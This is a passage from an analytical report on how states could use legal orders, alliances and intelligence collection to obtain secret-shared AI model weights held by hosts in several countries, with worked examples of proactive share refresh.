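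Under the US–UK agreement, neither country may target a company or person on the other's territory, and Britain may not target US citizens anywhere. British police therefore can't use it to demand an American owner's shares. In the first two years, British agencies sent more than 20,000 requests to American providers, nearly all of them for live interception, while the United States sent 63 to British ones. Most of the big providers are American, so Britain needs the agreement much more than the United States does.

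Canada has been negotiating a similar agreement with the United States since 2022. Bill C-22 in the Parliament of Canada would also make foreign decisions that compel companies to produce data enforceable in Canada. That provision covers only subscriber information and transmission data, meaning roughly who a customer is and when they communicated with whom, so it does not cover a share of a model's weights.

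None of the five hosts in the example layout is in the European Union, but the e-Evidence Regulation may still apply to them. A provider that serves customers in the EU must name an office or representative there to receive orders, and must produce the data wherever it keeps them. If the British, Swiss and Singaporean hosts all sell storage in Germany, a German judge could order them to produce their three shares, which are enough to rebuild the model. The hosts could object that their own law forbids disclosure, but a German court would review the objection. Fines can reach 2 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover. The regulation has applied for less than two months, so there is no real record of its use yet.

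The Second Protocol would change little for shares, which are stored content, because outside emergencies it speeds up access only to subscriber and traffic data. The UN convention covers stored content, but it leaves the decision to the government that receives the request, so it amounts to mutual legal assistance with more possible partners.

### Freezing a share while the others are sought

A request for disclosure can take months, so a state can first issue a preservation order, which requires a host to keep the data it has without yet disclosing it. In the United States, an agency can demand this of a provider for 90 days, and renew the demand once for another 90, without going to a judge. Canadian police can demand it for 21 days, or for 90 if the crime is foreign. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Switzerland belong to the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty under which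 each can ask another to preserve data for at least 60 days while the formal request is on its way. An EU preservation order under the e-Evidence rules also lasts 60 days and can be extended by 30.

A preservation order can weaken the protection of secret shares, even though it discloses nothing and so sounds harmless to a host. Issuing fresh shares makes a leaked one useless only if the hosts destroy the old ones, and the order forbids that. If a state freezes three shares from the same batch, those three will still rebuild the model even if the legal process for obtaining them takes a year.

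The hosts could make this harder by refreshing their shares on a fixed schedule. With a weekly refresh, the state would have to get the shares frozen at three hosts in three countries within the same week. That is difficult but possible, because parties to the Budapest Convention keep 24-hour contact points for urgent requests. A weekly refresh also takes little work only if the owner has divided a key rather than the weights. The hosts would have to delete their old shares on schedule without exception, and a host that destroys a share after an order arrives risks a charge of obstructing justice.

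### The order to OVHcloud

American law has received most of the attention, but *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act*, by the Canadian law firm Osler, points out that Canada and the United Kingdom have comparable powers. The Canadian power has now come into direct conflict with French law.

In April 2024 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police obtained an order against OVHcloud, a French cloud company, and its Canadian subsidiary. The police wanted subscriber and account data for four internet addresses, whose servers were in France, the United Kingdom and Australia, but did not ask for the contents of any messages. heise online's *Canadian Court*, which drew on the court documents, reports that the Canadian subsidiary had no technical access to the parent's data in Europe.

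A French blocking statute of 1968, strengthened in 2022, forbids French companies from giving economically sensitive information to foreign authorities except through official channels. The maximum penalty is six months in prison and a €90,000 fine. The French economy ministry wrote twice to warn that a direct disclosure would be illegal. But France was not trying to protect the suspects, since OVHcloud had already secured the data and the French justice ministry promised to speed up a formal request if Canada sent one.

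Judge Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order on 25 September 2025. *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a critical account by a Canadian lawyer who helps companies respond to police demands, sets out her reasons. She found that the French parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada because the group operated data centres there and presented itself online as one global business. She considered the risk of prosecution small because France had rarely enforced its blocking statute, and she found that the national security interest in the investigation outweighed respect for French law. She also held that the police could choose between an order and a treaty request.

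The idea of virtual presence comes from a 2018 British Columbia ruling about Craigslist, the classified-advertising site. Mondaq's *Expanding the scope of production orders* explains that the test is whether the recipient of the order is present in Canada, not where the data are. The lawyer objects that Craigslist had already promised to comply with a Canadian order, while OVHcloud's parent rejected Canadian jurisdiction from the start. That seems a fair distinction, since an order that a company has asked for hardly tests the court's power. He also argues that a subsidiary does not control its parent, and that the Canadian company's earlier help with a German address showed cooperation rather than control. He is right about subsidiaries, but that would not by itself defeat the OVHcloud ruling, because the judge also ordered the parent directly.

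In October 2025 OVHcloud asked the Ontario Superior Court to review the decision. The September ruling remains the latest known decision on the order, but on 31 July 2026 OVHcloud (2026) confirmed that Canadian authorities had charged the parent and the subsidiary with failing to comply and with obstruction of justice. The company intends to fight the charges and says that France would still process a treaty request within weeks.

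More than two years after the order, Canada was still trying to make OVHcloud produce the data. The AN.ON operators started logging while they appealed, and the police got the record. By refusing, OVHcloud has delayed disclosure for much longer, but it risks a conviction in a country where it has two data centres and many customers. A model owner would want hosts willing to do the same, and there may not be many. The blocking statute gave OVHcloud a reason to refuse, but it did not stop the Canadian court. Switzerland has a comparable rule, Article 271 of its criminal code, which punishes people who carry out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission. Given the Ontario ruling, the owner should look at how often such a rule leads to prosecutions as well as at its wording.

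Virtual presence can also be enough outside police work. In December 2023, *What digital sovereignty?* reported a Federal Court ruling that a company's virtual presence in Canada is enough for a court to order it to help the country's intelligence service carry out a warrant. The foreign company in that case was willing to help and wanted an order to manage its legal risk.

Diplomacy may limit these powers before the courts do. *What If the U.S. Demanded This?* (Geist, 2026) describes European conditions for Canadian cloud companies by imagining that Washington had demanded them. According to Geist, Canadian police and security agencies would have to give up any powers over cloud providers that conflict with the EU's rules on government access. If Canada accepts such terms, a host in an EU country would be a little safer from Ontario's demands, but the Swiss and Singaporean hosts would gain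 nothing.

### EncroChat: captured once, used in many countries

A state may not have to approach the host if another state already has a copy of the data. EncroChat sold encrypted phones that were popular with organised criminals, and it kept its servers at an OVH data centre in Roubaix, France. In the spring of 2020 French police, working with Dutch colleagues, used those servers to install software on the phones and copy their messages. They obtained data from about 32,000 of the 66,000 users, in 122 countries. Europol helped pass the material to other police forces, and thousands of arrests followed.

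About 4,600 of the users were in Germany. Prosecutors in Frankfurt asked France for their data through a European Investigation Order, the EU's instrument for obtaining evidence from another member state. A court in Berlin doubted that a prosecutor could do this without a judge. In April 2024 the EU Court of Justice held that a prosecutor could, if German law would let them obtain such evidence from another German authority. The prosecutors did not have to show that German police could lawfully have hacked the phones themselves.

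The court did add some protection. A state that intercepts phones in another member state must notify that state, and if a defendant cannot comment effectively on evidence that is likely to weigh heavily in the verdict, a criminal court must disregard it. But the second rule applies at trial, which would be too late for a model owner, just as the rulings in the AN.ON case came too late.

The EncroChat ruling suggests that passing on data, such as a share of a model's weights, can require much less justification than capturing it. The ruling binds only EU states, but the Budapest Convention lets its parties send each other what they find in their own investigations without waiting for a request. If Canadian police seized the Canadian host's servers in an unrelated fraud case, they might lawfully pass the share to the United States without being asked, and the owner might never hear of the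 transfer.

### Could weights be evidence?

All these instruments exist for criminal investigations, and their drafters were mainly thinking of messages, photographs and account records. The wording can still cover a share of model weights kept in cloud storage, because the model owner is the hosting company's customer and the share is one of the customer's files. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*, an American warrant for the contents of such a file requires probable cause that they contain evidence of a crime.

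Some plausible crimes would qualify. If prosecutors believe that one developer stole another's model, they may want to compare the two sets of weights. If a model helped somebody build a weapon, they may want to run that exact version. A court could often meet such a need without giving prosecutors the whole file, and the owner would certainly ask it to. For example, the court could let experts test the model on the owner's premises, or order the owner to hand over only the relevant layers.

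Secret sharing makes the prosecutors' task harder, because one share is random noise and is useless as evidence on its own. To justify their request to Swiss officials, the Americans would have to explain that they plan to combine the share with two others to rebuild the model. The Swiss could then refuse or attach conditions. Mutual legal assistance treaties often restrict the use of evidence to the case in the request, but that restriction is hard to enforce once the shares have arrived, because a government that has rebuilt a model for a trial can also run it for other purposes, and Switzerland would have no good way of finding out.

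A government that simply wants the model for its own use has no crime to cite in the request. It could invent one, but several foreign authorities might then examine the claim. Otherwise it would need different laws, such as emergency or defence powers, which a treaty on criminal evidence does not oblige other states to help enforce.

### Recounting the example layout

If the owner keeps the right to recall its shares, the United States still has a legal route to all five, and so to the whole model. Canada may now have one too, at least on paper. On the reasoning of the OVHcloud ruling, if the owner sells its service to Canadians, an Ontario judge could order it to produce all five shares, wherever the hosts are. Canada would find such an order harder to enforce than the United States would, since it could put pressure only on the owner's Canadian business and on staff who travel there. A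 host in Switzerland might also hesitate to return its share if it knew that a foreign court was behind the request.

If the owner cannot recall the shares, the result depends on who hosts them. If the hosts are five local organisations with no foreign parents, customers or rented servers, each state can order the handover of one share. If the British and Singaporean hosts are subsidiaries of American cloud companies, the United States can order the handover of three without asking another government, and the owner gains nothing by giving up the right of recall.

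Mutual legal assistance could raise the number of shares American authorities can obtain to three, even with five independent hosts. In a genuine prosecution the British and Canadian authorities would probably help, and preservation orders would keep the shares in place for the months this takes. Not every such case would be a failure of the scheme, since authorities in three countries would have accepted that the crime justified the disclosure.

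## Apple's British access order and the Five Eyes

Outside a criminal case, no treaty on evidence obliges Britain or Canada to fetch a share for the United States. They might do so anyway, because all three belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, along with Australia and New Zealand. Together, the three countries have enough shares in the example layout to rebuild the model. The alliance's early agreements suggest that its members share a great deal of intelligence by default, but in 2025 the United States openly opposed a British order to an American company.

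### What the Five Eyes agreed to share

The Five Eyes alliance grew out of codebreaking in the Second World War. The United States and Britain signed the agreement now called UKUSA on 5 March 1946, and over the next ten years added appendices that also covered Australia, Canada and New Zealand, according to the National Security Agency's (NSA) *UKUSA Agreement Release*. NSA intercepts foreign communications for the United States, and GCHQ does the same for Britain. The agreement's current terms are secret, but when the two agencies published the early texts, NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010) described it as still the foundation of their cooperation.

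One of the published files, NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), contains a revision that representatives of the two agencies had informally agreed by October 1956. Each side gives the other all its raw intercepts, finished reports and technical material "continuously, currently, and without request", and can exclude something only if the other agrees. The rule for codebreaking techniques is looser. Either side may withhold one when its special interests require, but it must say so and describe the technique well enough to convey its significance. Either side can end the whole agreement at any time by giving notice.

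This duty applies to communications that an agency has already collected. If GCHQ recorded the Swiss host's messages during an MPC computation, it would pass the recording to NSA without waiting for a request. But none of the agreement's thirteen paragraphs obliges GCHQ to take a file from a British company because NSA wants it. The agreement covers only foreign communications, and its definition of a foreign country excludes the United States and the Commonwealth, so it would not normally cover messages between an American owner and a British host. It also requires the other side's consent before an agency gives intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially, so an American agency that obtained part of a model from British intercepts would need British consent to give it to an American company for commercial use.

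Privacy guides often warn of wider groups called the "Nine Eyes" and "Fourteen Eyes". The evidence for them comes mainly from NSA documents that former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. The Nine Eyes are the Five Eyes plus Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Fourteen Eyes, formally called SIGINT Seniors Europe, also include Belgium, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden. The documents describe this larger group as a forum for exchanging signals intelligence, mostly on military matters, and don't show that its members share everything by default.

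Switzerland and Singapore are in neither group, but both have ties to the alliance. Leaked documents list Switzerland among the countries with which the NSA cooperates on selected subjects, and Singapore as a member of a similar forum for the Pacific. In 2020 a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign intelligence services were behind Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. It is therefore not safe to assume that these two host governments would never help the United States, although the assumption makes counting easier.

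### The notice to Apple

In January 2025 the British Home Office secretly gave Apple a technical capability notice. Such a notice requires a company to be able to supply data when the police or an intelligence agency later bring a warrant, and it can require the company to remove encryption it has applied. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary issues the notice, a judicial commissioner must approve it, and the company may not reveal it without permission. The Home Secretary can give notices to companies outside Britain and can require them to act outside Britain.

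The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for Apple's iCloud storage that gives only the user the keys to their backups, photos and notes. When the setting is off, Apple keeps the keys and can answer legal requests, as International Business Times UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* explains.

The Washington Post revealed the notice on 7 February 2025. FIPR (2025), a British think tank on information policy, wrote that the notice covered Apple's users worldwide and that the ban on disclosure extended to the US Congress. According to Computer Weekly, a tribunal document from August 2025 also treated the obligations as global. The document was based on "assumed facts", which let the parties argue the case in public without the government confirming anything. It also indicated that the notice did not give British agencies bulk access, because they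 would still need a warrant for each target.

Later in February Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain but kept it everywhere else. The Record suggests that Apple effectively complied, while FIPR calls the move a refusal. Which description fits depends mostly on where the customers are. Apple can decrypt the backups of British customers who don't have the setting, which is what the Home Office wanted. But if the notice applied worldwide, Apple had not complied for customers in other countries.

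Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports the government's argument that it needed to be able to access individuals' encrypted data with a warrant, to protect national security and fight crime. A warrant is of little use if the company that receives it can't read the data. The government also says that its powers have legal safeguards and that it uses them only when necessary and proportionate, according to CADE's *Apple challenges UK order on access to encrypted iCloud data*. Apple answered that its customers need the strongest available protection against data breaches and hacking, and that it had never built a backdoor or master key and never would. British warrants restrict only British officials, so a hacker could still find and use such a capability, and another government could still order Apple to use it.

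### Washington objects, and then stops

Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, warned that the order could undermine Americans' privacy, and President Trump compared it to something one hears about with China. Their criticism departed from the US position during Trump's first term, when the United States joined the other Five Eyes governments in 2018 and 2020 in publicly urging technology companies to give the authorities lawful access to encrypted data.

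In July 2025 the Financial Times quoted a British official saying that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. But on 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September. This one applied only to British users, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. (A Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post, *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, dates the second notice to July.) Two senior British government figures told the Financial Times that Washington was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw its order.

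Apple had meanwhile challenged the first notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the British court for complaints about surveillance. The government asked the tribunal to keep even the existence of the case secret. The judges who heard that request, Singh and Johnson (2025), refused it in April. On 6 October the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim, with the agreement of both sides, because of a "change in circumstances". The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty continued with a separate claim, and Apple brought a new one in July 2026.

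On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the notice's existence could be made public. The government had argued that confirming it would help hostile actors. According to press reports described in the judgment, British sources had already confirmed the notice while the government officially refused to confirm or deny it (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised the press briefings. The judges also noted that anyone could find out whether the notice existed by asking Google's chatbot.

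The notice's contents remain secret, and the tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple is challenging the notice on five grounds. It argues that the power does not extend to interception outside Britain, and that the government can't use it to dictate what security a company offers its customers. Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* lists the other three grounds as a lack of proper consultation, a disproportionate interference with human rights, and discrimination against Apple compared with other technology companies.

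### A secret order to the owner

The owner in the example layout is an American company, so it might expect secret orders from its own government. The Apple case shows that an allied government can issue them too. A British notice can apply to companies that carry or store communications for people in Britain. That probably includes cloud hosts and might include an AI developer with a popular chatbot. A notice has to serve the Act's purposes, such as intercepting communications, so the Home Office could not straightforwardly use one to demand a model's weights. But a notice could require the owner to change the software that handles users' conversations. If the hosts run the same software for MPC, a change made to expose conversations could also make the shares easier to steal.

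The secrecy makes this harder to defend against. If the owner could not tell the Swiss host why it was changing the software, the host would have to detect the change itself or treat the owner's unusual behaviour as a warning. The public learned of Apple's notice from a leak, and Apple's withdrawal of the feature seemed to confirm it. The British government did let Apple brief some American officials, but a letter from two members of Congress, quoted in the Carmichael and colleagues judgment, suggests that Apple could speak only to the vice president, the attorney general and their staff, and not to Congress.

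An ally's objection can still work. The United States got Britain to give up access to Americans' data within about seven months, without any court ruling on the notice. It seems to have lost interest once the order covered only British users. Washington was defending its own citizens rather than the principle that companies should be free to encrypt, and Britain had much to lose from a quarrel with its most important intelligence partner.

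The United States would probably resist even harder if Britain tried to get the weights of a leading American model, so a US owner can expect some protection from British demands. The owner should be less confident that Britain would protect the British host's share from American demands, because Britain has less influence in Washington than the United States has in London, and less reason to protect an American company from its own government.

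### Receiving what an agency could not collect at home

The legal limits on receiving intelligence from allies are looser than the limits on collecting it. After the Snowden leaks, Liberty, Privacy International and other groups complained that GCHQ could obtain British people's communications through the NSA's Prism programme, which collected data from American internet companies, and its Upstream programme, which tapped cables. In *Liberty v GCHQ*, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal held in December 2014 that the rules for requesting this data were by then lawful, so the sharing could continue. Two months later it held that, until the government disclosed a summary of its internal rules during the case, they had been unlawful because the public had not been told enough about them.

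The groups took their complaint to the European Court of Human Rights, together with challenges to Britain's own bulk interception. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the court found that the bulk interception regime lacked adequate safeguards and violated the right to privacy. But by twelve votes to five it accepted the rules for receiving intercepted material from foreign agencies. It held that requests must have a clear basis in domestic law, with effective guarantees against using them to get around that law. The court also required agencies to protect the material they receive and an independent body to supervise the arrangement.

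A British agency that wants raw intercepts from a foreign partner normally needs both a British warrant covering the communications and a reason for needing the partner's help. It can ask without a warrant only in exceptional circumstances, such as when interception from Britain is not technically feasible, and only if it is not deliberately avoiding the law. If the agency believes the person to be intercepted will be in the United Kingdom, the Channel Islands or the Isle of Man, the 2016 Act requires a warrant before it asks.

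Executive Order 12333, which governs US intelligence agencies, forbids them to ask anyone else to do what the order prohibits them from doing. In Canada, a Federal Court judge found in 2013 that the country's security service had obtained warrants without telling the court that it would ask foreign partners to help intercept the communications of Canadians abroad.

These rules apply mainly when an agency requests material. If a partner sends material unprompted, the recipient must still handle it properly, but a court or regulator has no request to assess. In the UKUSA text, the allies promise to share material this way. The two rulings are good evidence that material passes between the allies under lawful arrangements, though the tribunal worked from assumed facts and did not establish how much GCHQ received.

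The court rulings are weaker evidence about a share of model weights, because the courts were considering people's privacy in their communications, whereas a share is a company's property and looks like random numbers. If GCHQ offered NSA the British host's share, the rules on requests would do little to stop NSA from accepting. The main obstacle is that GCHQ would first need legal authority to take the share. A British warrant to break into the host's computers would have to be necessary for a purpose such as British national security or fighting serious crime, and a judicial commissioner would have to approve it. In an emergency, ministers might well argue that helping the United States secure a dangerous model met that test.

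### When allies refuse

The same governments have also withheld intelligence from each other. In January 2016 Canada's defence minister disclosed that the country's signals intelligence agency had stopped sharing some metadata with the other Five Eyes members because it had failed to remove Canadians' identifying details properly. Sharing was not to resume until he was satisfied that those details were protected. The limit came from Canadian privacy law, not from a political dispute.

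In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean. According to its sources, British officials believed that American strikes on the boats were illegal and did not want to be complicit. Canada had reportedly also told the United States not to use Canadian intelligence for the strikes. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the report about Britain false, and the British government did not confirm it. The United States has also reportedly withheld intelligence from its allies. CBS News reported in August 2025 that Gabbard had ordered American agencies not to share information about the Russia-Ukraine peace negotiations with foreign partners, including the other Five Eyes countries.

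The alliance survived these episodes, each of which concerned one kind of information, and the rest of the exchange seems to have continued. They show that an ally can refuse when it has a legal or political reason, so it is wrong to treat the five governments as a single party on every question. Still, it is easier for Britain to refuse to help with a strike its officials think illegal than to refuse to help contain a model that the United States describes as a threat to both countries. If Britain and Canada believed the same warning, they could each reach the same decision without being ordered to.

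### What correlation does to the odds

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of three hosts has a 30 percent chance of giving up its share. If the hosts decide independently, the chance that all three give up their shares is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7 percent. If a single decision binds all three, the chance is 30 percent, about eleven times as high.

Real allies probably fall somewhere between deciding independently and deciding together. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the three follow a joint decision, and that otherwise they decide independently. The probability of losing all three shares is then 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.027, or about 5.4 percent, twice the 2.7 percent if they always decided independently.

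The 2.7 percent also applies to only one set of three hosts, but any three of the five shares in the example layout can rebuild the model, and there are ten such sets. If each host independently had a 0.3 probability of giving in, at least three of the five would do so about 16 percent of the time. Placing shares in unrelated countries therefore helps much less if each host is easy to persuade.

### The example layout with one bloc or three states

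If the owner can't recall its shares and the hosts are local organisations with no foreign ties, every state has a reach of one when the allies act separately. When they act as one party, each ally's reach rises to three, which meets the threshold.

The owner can fix this by moving the Canadian share to a country outside the alliance, such as Brazil. The allies can then reach only two shares, and the model still survives the loss of any two hosts, which it would not if the owner raised the threshold instead. Moving the share is therefore better if the owner can find a reliable host in the new country. The allies would still need only one more share, from Brazil, Switzerland or Singapore, to reconstruct the weights.

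An owner choosing hosts should count the Five Eyes countries as one party, even though they sometimes refuse each other's requests. If the owner counts them separately and they act together, it loses the model, whereas counting them as one unnecessarily only means finding one more host outside the alliance.

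## MUSCULAR: intelligence collection from servers abroad

If an intelligence agency can take a share held abroad itself, it does not need an ally's help. MUSCULAR, a joint GCHQ and NSA programme, collected two American companies' data outside the United States, where American law gave it less protection. A model owner that sends shares abroad to escape its own government could therefore make some of them easier to take.

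### The tap between the data centres

Google and Yahoo store users' data in data centres on several continents and copy it between them over fibre-optic cables. On 30 October 2013 the Washington Post, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden and interviews with officials, reported that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had secretly tapped these links. The tap was outside the United States, apparently in Britain, and an unnamed telecommunications company gave the agencies access. Google encrypted the connection between a user and its servers, but it removed the encryption where the traffic entered its own network. The agencies could therefore read the data travelling between its data centres without breaking any encryption.

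Iowa Public Radio's *NSA has broken Google and Yahoo data centers* reports 181,280,466 new records for the 30 days to 9 January 2013. These included details of who had e-mailed whom, as well as text, audio and video. British staff let the NSA contribute 100,000 search terms, more than twice the number it used in Prism, according to the extract in La Quadrature du Net's *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say*. The Washington Post said even 100,000 terms could not easily account for the millions of records that reportedly reached NSA headquarters each day.

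Some of this traffic came from the companies' routine internal transfers. When Yahoo moved a large number of mailboxes between data centres, the copies overwhelmed one of the NSA's main databases. A model owner makes a similar transfer when it first sends out its shares. All five leave from the same place, so if the links are unencrypted, one tap near the owner's data centre could record the whole model.

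Democracy Now!'s *NSA Secretly Breaking Into Google, Yahoo Data Links* (2013) reported that Google's chief legal officer said the company was "outraged". Within six weeks, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft had announced that they were encrypting the links between their data centres or soon would. Nobody outside the agencies knows whether MUSCULAR still exists.

### Why it mattered that the tap was abroad

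Inside the United States, an agency normally has to use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 to get a company's data for foreign intelligence. A secret court oversees this collection, and the company receives an order or directive that it can challenge in that court. Prism worked this way. The court has sometimes ruled against the government. In October 2011 it found that part of the NSA's collection from cables inside the country violated both the Act and the Constitution, and the agency had to change how it handled the data.

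Most collection abroad instead comes under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. Agencies acting under it follow procedures that the attorney general approves. They don't have to serve an order on the company, so it has no chance to object. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google 'outraged' by NSA targeting of international data centers* points out that the secret court had no oversight of MUSCULAR because the interception took place outside the United States. Inspectors general and congressional committees can examine such a programme, but a judge usually doesn't have to approve it first.

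An American owner keeps some protection abroad. The executive order counts a company incorporated in the United States as a "United States person". Before an agency uses a technique against such a person abroad that would need a warrant in a criminal case, the attorney general must find probable cause that the technique is directed against a foreign power or its agent. Since 2008, FISA has also required a court order for many kinds of collection that target Americans outside the country. The constitutional ban on unreasonable searches applies to Americans' property abroad, although a federal appeals court held in 2008 that such searches need no warrant.

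How much this helps the owner depends on whom the agency names as its target. If the NSA breaks into the Swiss host's computers, it can say its target is a Swiss company, which has none of these protections. The owner could reply that the agency is really after an American company's property. That argument seems stronger, but the owner would probably never learn of the break-in, so government lawyers would decide the question among themselves.

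An owner who moves a share abroad gains protection against its own government's orders but loses some protection against theft by that government. The US government can easily demand a share stored in Virginia, but the owner will usually know about the demand and can contest it in court. Demanding a share stored in Zurich is harder, but the government faces fewer legal obstacles to taking it in secret.

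### British and German hacking powers

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence agency needs a warrant for hacking, which the Act calls "equipment interference", if its staff do any of the work from Britain, even if the computer is in Singapore. A minister issues the warrant, and a judicial commissioner must approve it, or review it within three working days if the case is urgent. GCHQ staff in Cheltenham would need a judge's approval to break into the Singapore host, whereas NSA staff in Maryland would not. If British officers do all the work abroad, an older law lets a minister authorise it without a judge's prior approval. The 2016 Act also allows bulk warrants, which can cover many foreign computers at once.

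Germany has gone further than the United States in protecting foreigners from its own spies. In May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the BND, the foreign intelligence service, must respect constitutional rights when it intercepts foreigners' communications abroad. The US Supreme Court, by contrast, held in 1990 that the American ban on unreasonable searches does not cover foreigners' property abroad. The German government responded to the 2020 ruling with the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des BND-Gesetzes* (2021), a bill to give the BND's surveillance a new legal basis. But the bill also gave the BND the power to break into foreigners' computers abroad, as the Hochschule des Bundes für öffentliche Verwaltung, a college for federal officials, explained to parliament.

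A much broader reform is close to becoming law. The German parliament passed it on 13 November 2026 by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions, according to the Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026). *German parliament passes law giving spy agencies hacking, sabotage powers* (Martin, 2026) reports that it would let German agencies hack foreign systems, sabotage adversaries' supply chains and disable the servers of hostile state-backed hackers. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, is due to hold its final deliberation on 18 December, according to taz's *Reform der Nachrichtendienste*.

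An independent council must approve especially intrusive measures in advance. In urgent cases, the agencies can begin first and submit the measure immediately afterwards (Berliner Zeitung, *Geheimdienste dürfen künftig hacken, Daten mit KI auswerten und Wohnungen betreten*).

At the request of a civil-liberties group, Schantz (2026) criticised the July draft in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste*. The draft would have let the BND secretly enter the systems of a telecommunications provider in Germany if the provider was controlled by a foreign company or had disobeyed an order. The federal cybersecurity office would have had to tell the BND about software flaws that manufacturers had not yet discovered. The draft also named AI as an example of the "disruptive technologies" in which the BND should look for threats.

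Parliament amended the bill before passing it, so the final rules may differ on these points. If the provision about providers that disobey orders survived, it would affect any host that also sells telecommunications in Germany. OVHcloud has so far kept its data from the Canadian police by refusing their order, but under a rule like this, refusing would give the state legal grounds to break in.

### Entering the hosts

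If the hosts encrypt their links properly, a tap like MUSCULAR would record little more than which host sent data to which, how much, and when. To get the weights, the agency would have to obtain shares from the machines that hold them, and in the example layout it would need three of the five. The United States can order its own host to hand over one share, so the agency would have to break into two of the other four hosts. If Britain passed on its host's share, the agency would have to break into only one.

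States have broken into companies similar to these hosts, including in friendly countries. In 2013 Belgacom, then Belgium's largest telecommunications company, found sophisticated spying software on its computers. According to documents leaked by Snowden, Britain's GCHQ was behind the intrusion. Belgium is a NATO ally of Britain, and the Belgian state owned most of Belgacom.

A host can make a break-in much harder by keeping its share on drives that never connect to a network, as ICANN does with the root key. The agency would then have to get someone into the building. But this works only for a model in storage, because hosts that run the model by MPC must stay online.

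### Refreshing the shares

An agency could break into the three hosts at different times. If it copied the Swiss share this year and the Singaporean one next year, the two would still fit together. In 1991 the cryptographers Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung studied an attacker who moves between machines like a virus and may eventually visit all of them, but controls only some at any one time. Amir Herzberg, Stanisław Jarecki, Hugo Krawczyk and Yung applied this idea to secret sharing in 1995. In their method, proactive refresh, the hosts change all their shares at regular intervals without changing the secret.

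The first section's parabola, 37 + 20x + 5x² modulo 101, gave the five hosts the shares 62, 97, 41, 96 and 60. To refresh them, the hosts add a second random parabola whose value at zero is zero, say 8x + 3x². Its values at the five hosts' points are 11, 28, 51, 80 and 14. Adding these to the old shares modulo 101 gives the new shares 73, 24, 92, 75 and 74. They lie on the parabola 37 + 28x + 8x², whose value at zero is still 37.

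Suppose a thief copied the first two hosts' shares before the refresh and the third host's share afterwards. The parabola through 62, 97 and 92 gives 88 at zero, which isn't the secret. The thief can't correct the mistake, because all 101 possible secrets remain equally likely.

No single host should choose the second parabola, because it would then know how every share had changed. So each host picks its own parabola, sends every other host the value at that host's point, and adds up the five values it ends up with. Herzberg and colleagues also included checks to catch a host that sends wrong values. Without them, one host could choose a parabola that is not zero at zero, which would alter the secret and damage the model.

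A refresh does not remove an intruder, so if the agency's software is still running on the Swiss host, it will copy the new share. The hosts therefore have to reinstall their machines from a clean copy as part of each refresh. An intruder who is present during the refresh sees both the old share and the new one, so that host counts as lost in both periods.

### What a refresh costs

For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, every share is 2 terabytes (TB), and so is the set of values one host sends another. Each of the five hosts sends 2 TB to each of the other four, so a naive refresh moves 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 TB. Each host sends 8 TB and receives 8 TB. This takes just under two hours on a connection of 10 gigabits per second in each direction, so a frontier developer could refresh the shares every week.

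The hosts can avoid nearly all of this traffic by sharing random seeds. A seed is a short random number, typically 32 bytes, that a generator expands into a stream of numbers as long as the model. Anyone with the same seed gets the same stream, so the hosts can send the seed instead of the stream.

In the example layout, each group of four hosts agrees on a seed that the fifth host doesn't know. For every weight, the four take the next number c from the stream generated by the seed, and each adds c·x·(x − a) to its share, where x is its own point and a is the fifth host's point. This expression is zero at x = 0, so the secret stays the same, and zero at x = a, so the fifth host has nothing to add. The hosts repeat the step for all five groups of four. If every member contributes 32 random bytes to each group's seed, the exchange takes less than 2 kilobytes of random data instead of 40 TB.

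The hosts still have to generate the long streams themselves, which takes computing time but no traffic between countries. Using seeds is also less secure in principle than using truly random values, because the protection depends on the generator, much as an encrypted file's secrecy depends on the cipher. If the values were truly random, even unlimited computing power would not help a thief who has shares from different periods.

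Whichever method the hosts use, an agency could target the messages they exchange during a refresh. Suppose it recorded everything the Singapore host sent and received, and later stole the keys to that host's links. The received messages would give it the other hosts' contributions, and the sent ones would let it work out Singapore's own. It would then know how the Singapore share had changed and could convert the new share back into the old one. The German reform would let the BND keep intercepted content for up to six months, according to Berliner Zeitung, which would give it time to steal the keys. The hosts can prevent this by using a new encryption key for each connection and deleting it afterwards, so that keys stolen later can't decrypt the old recordings.

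### Old shares

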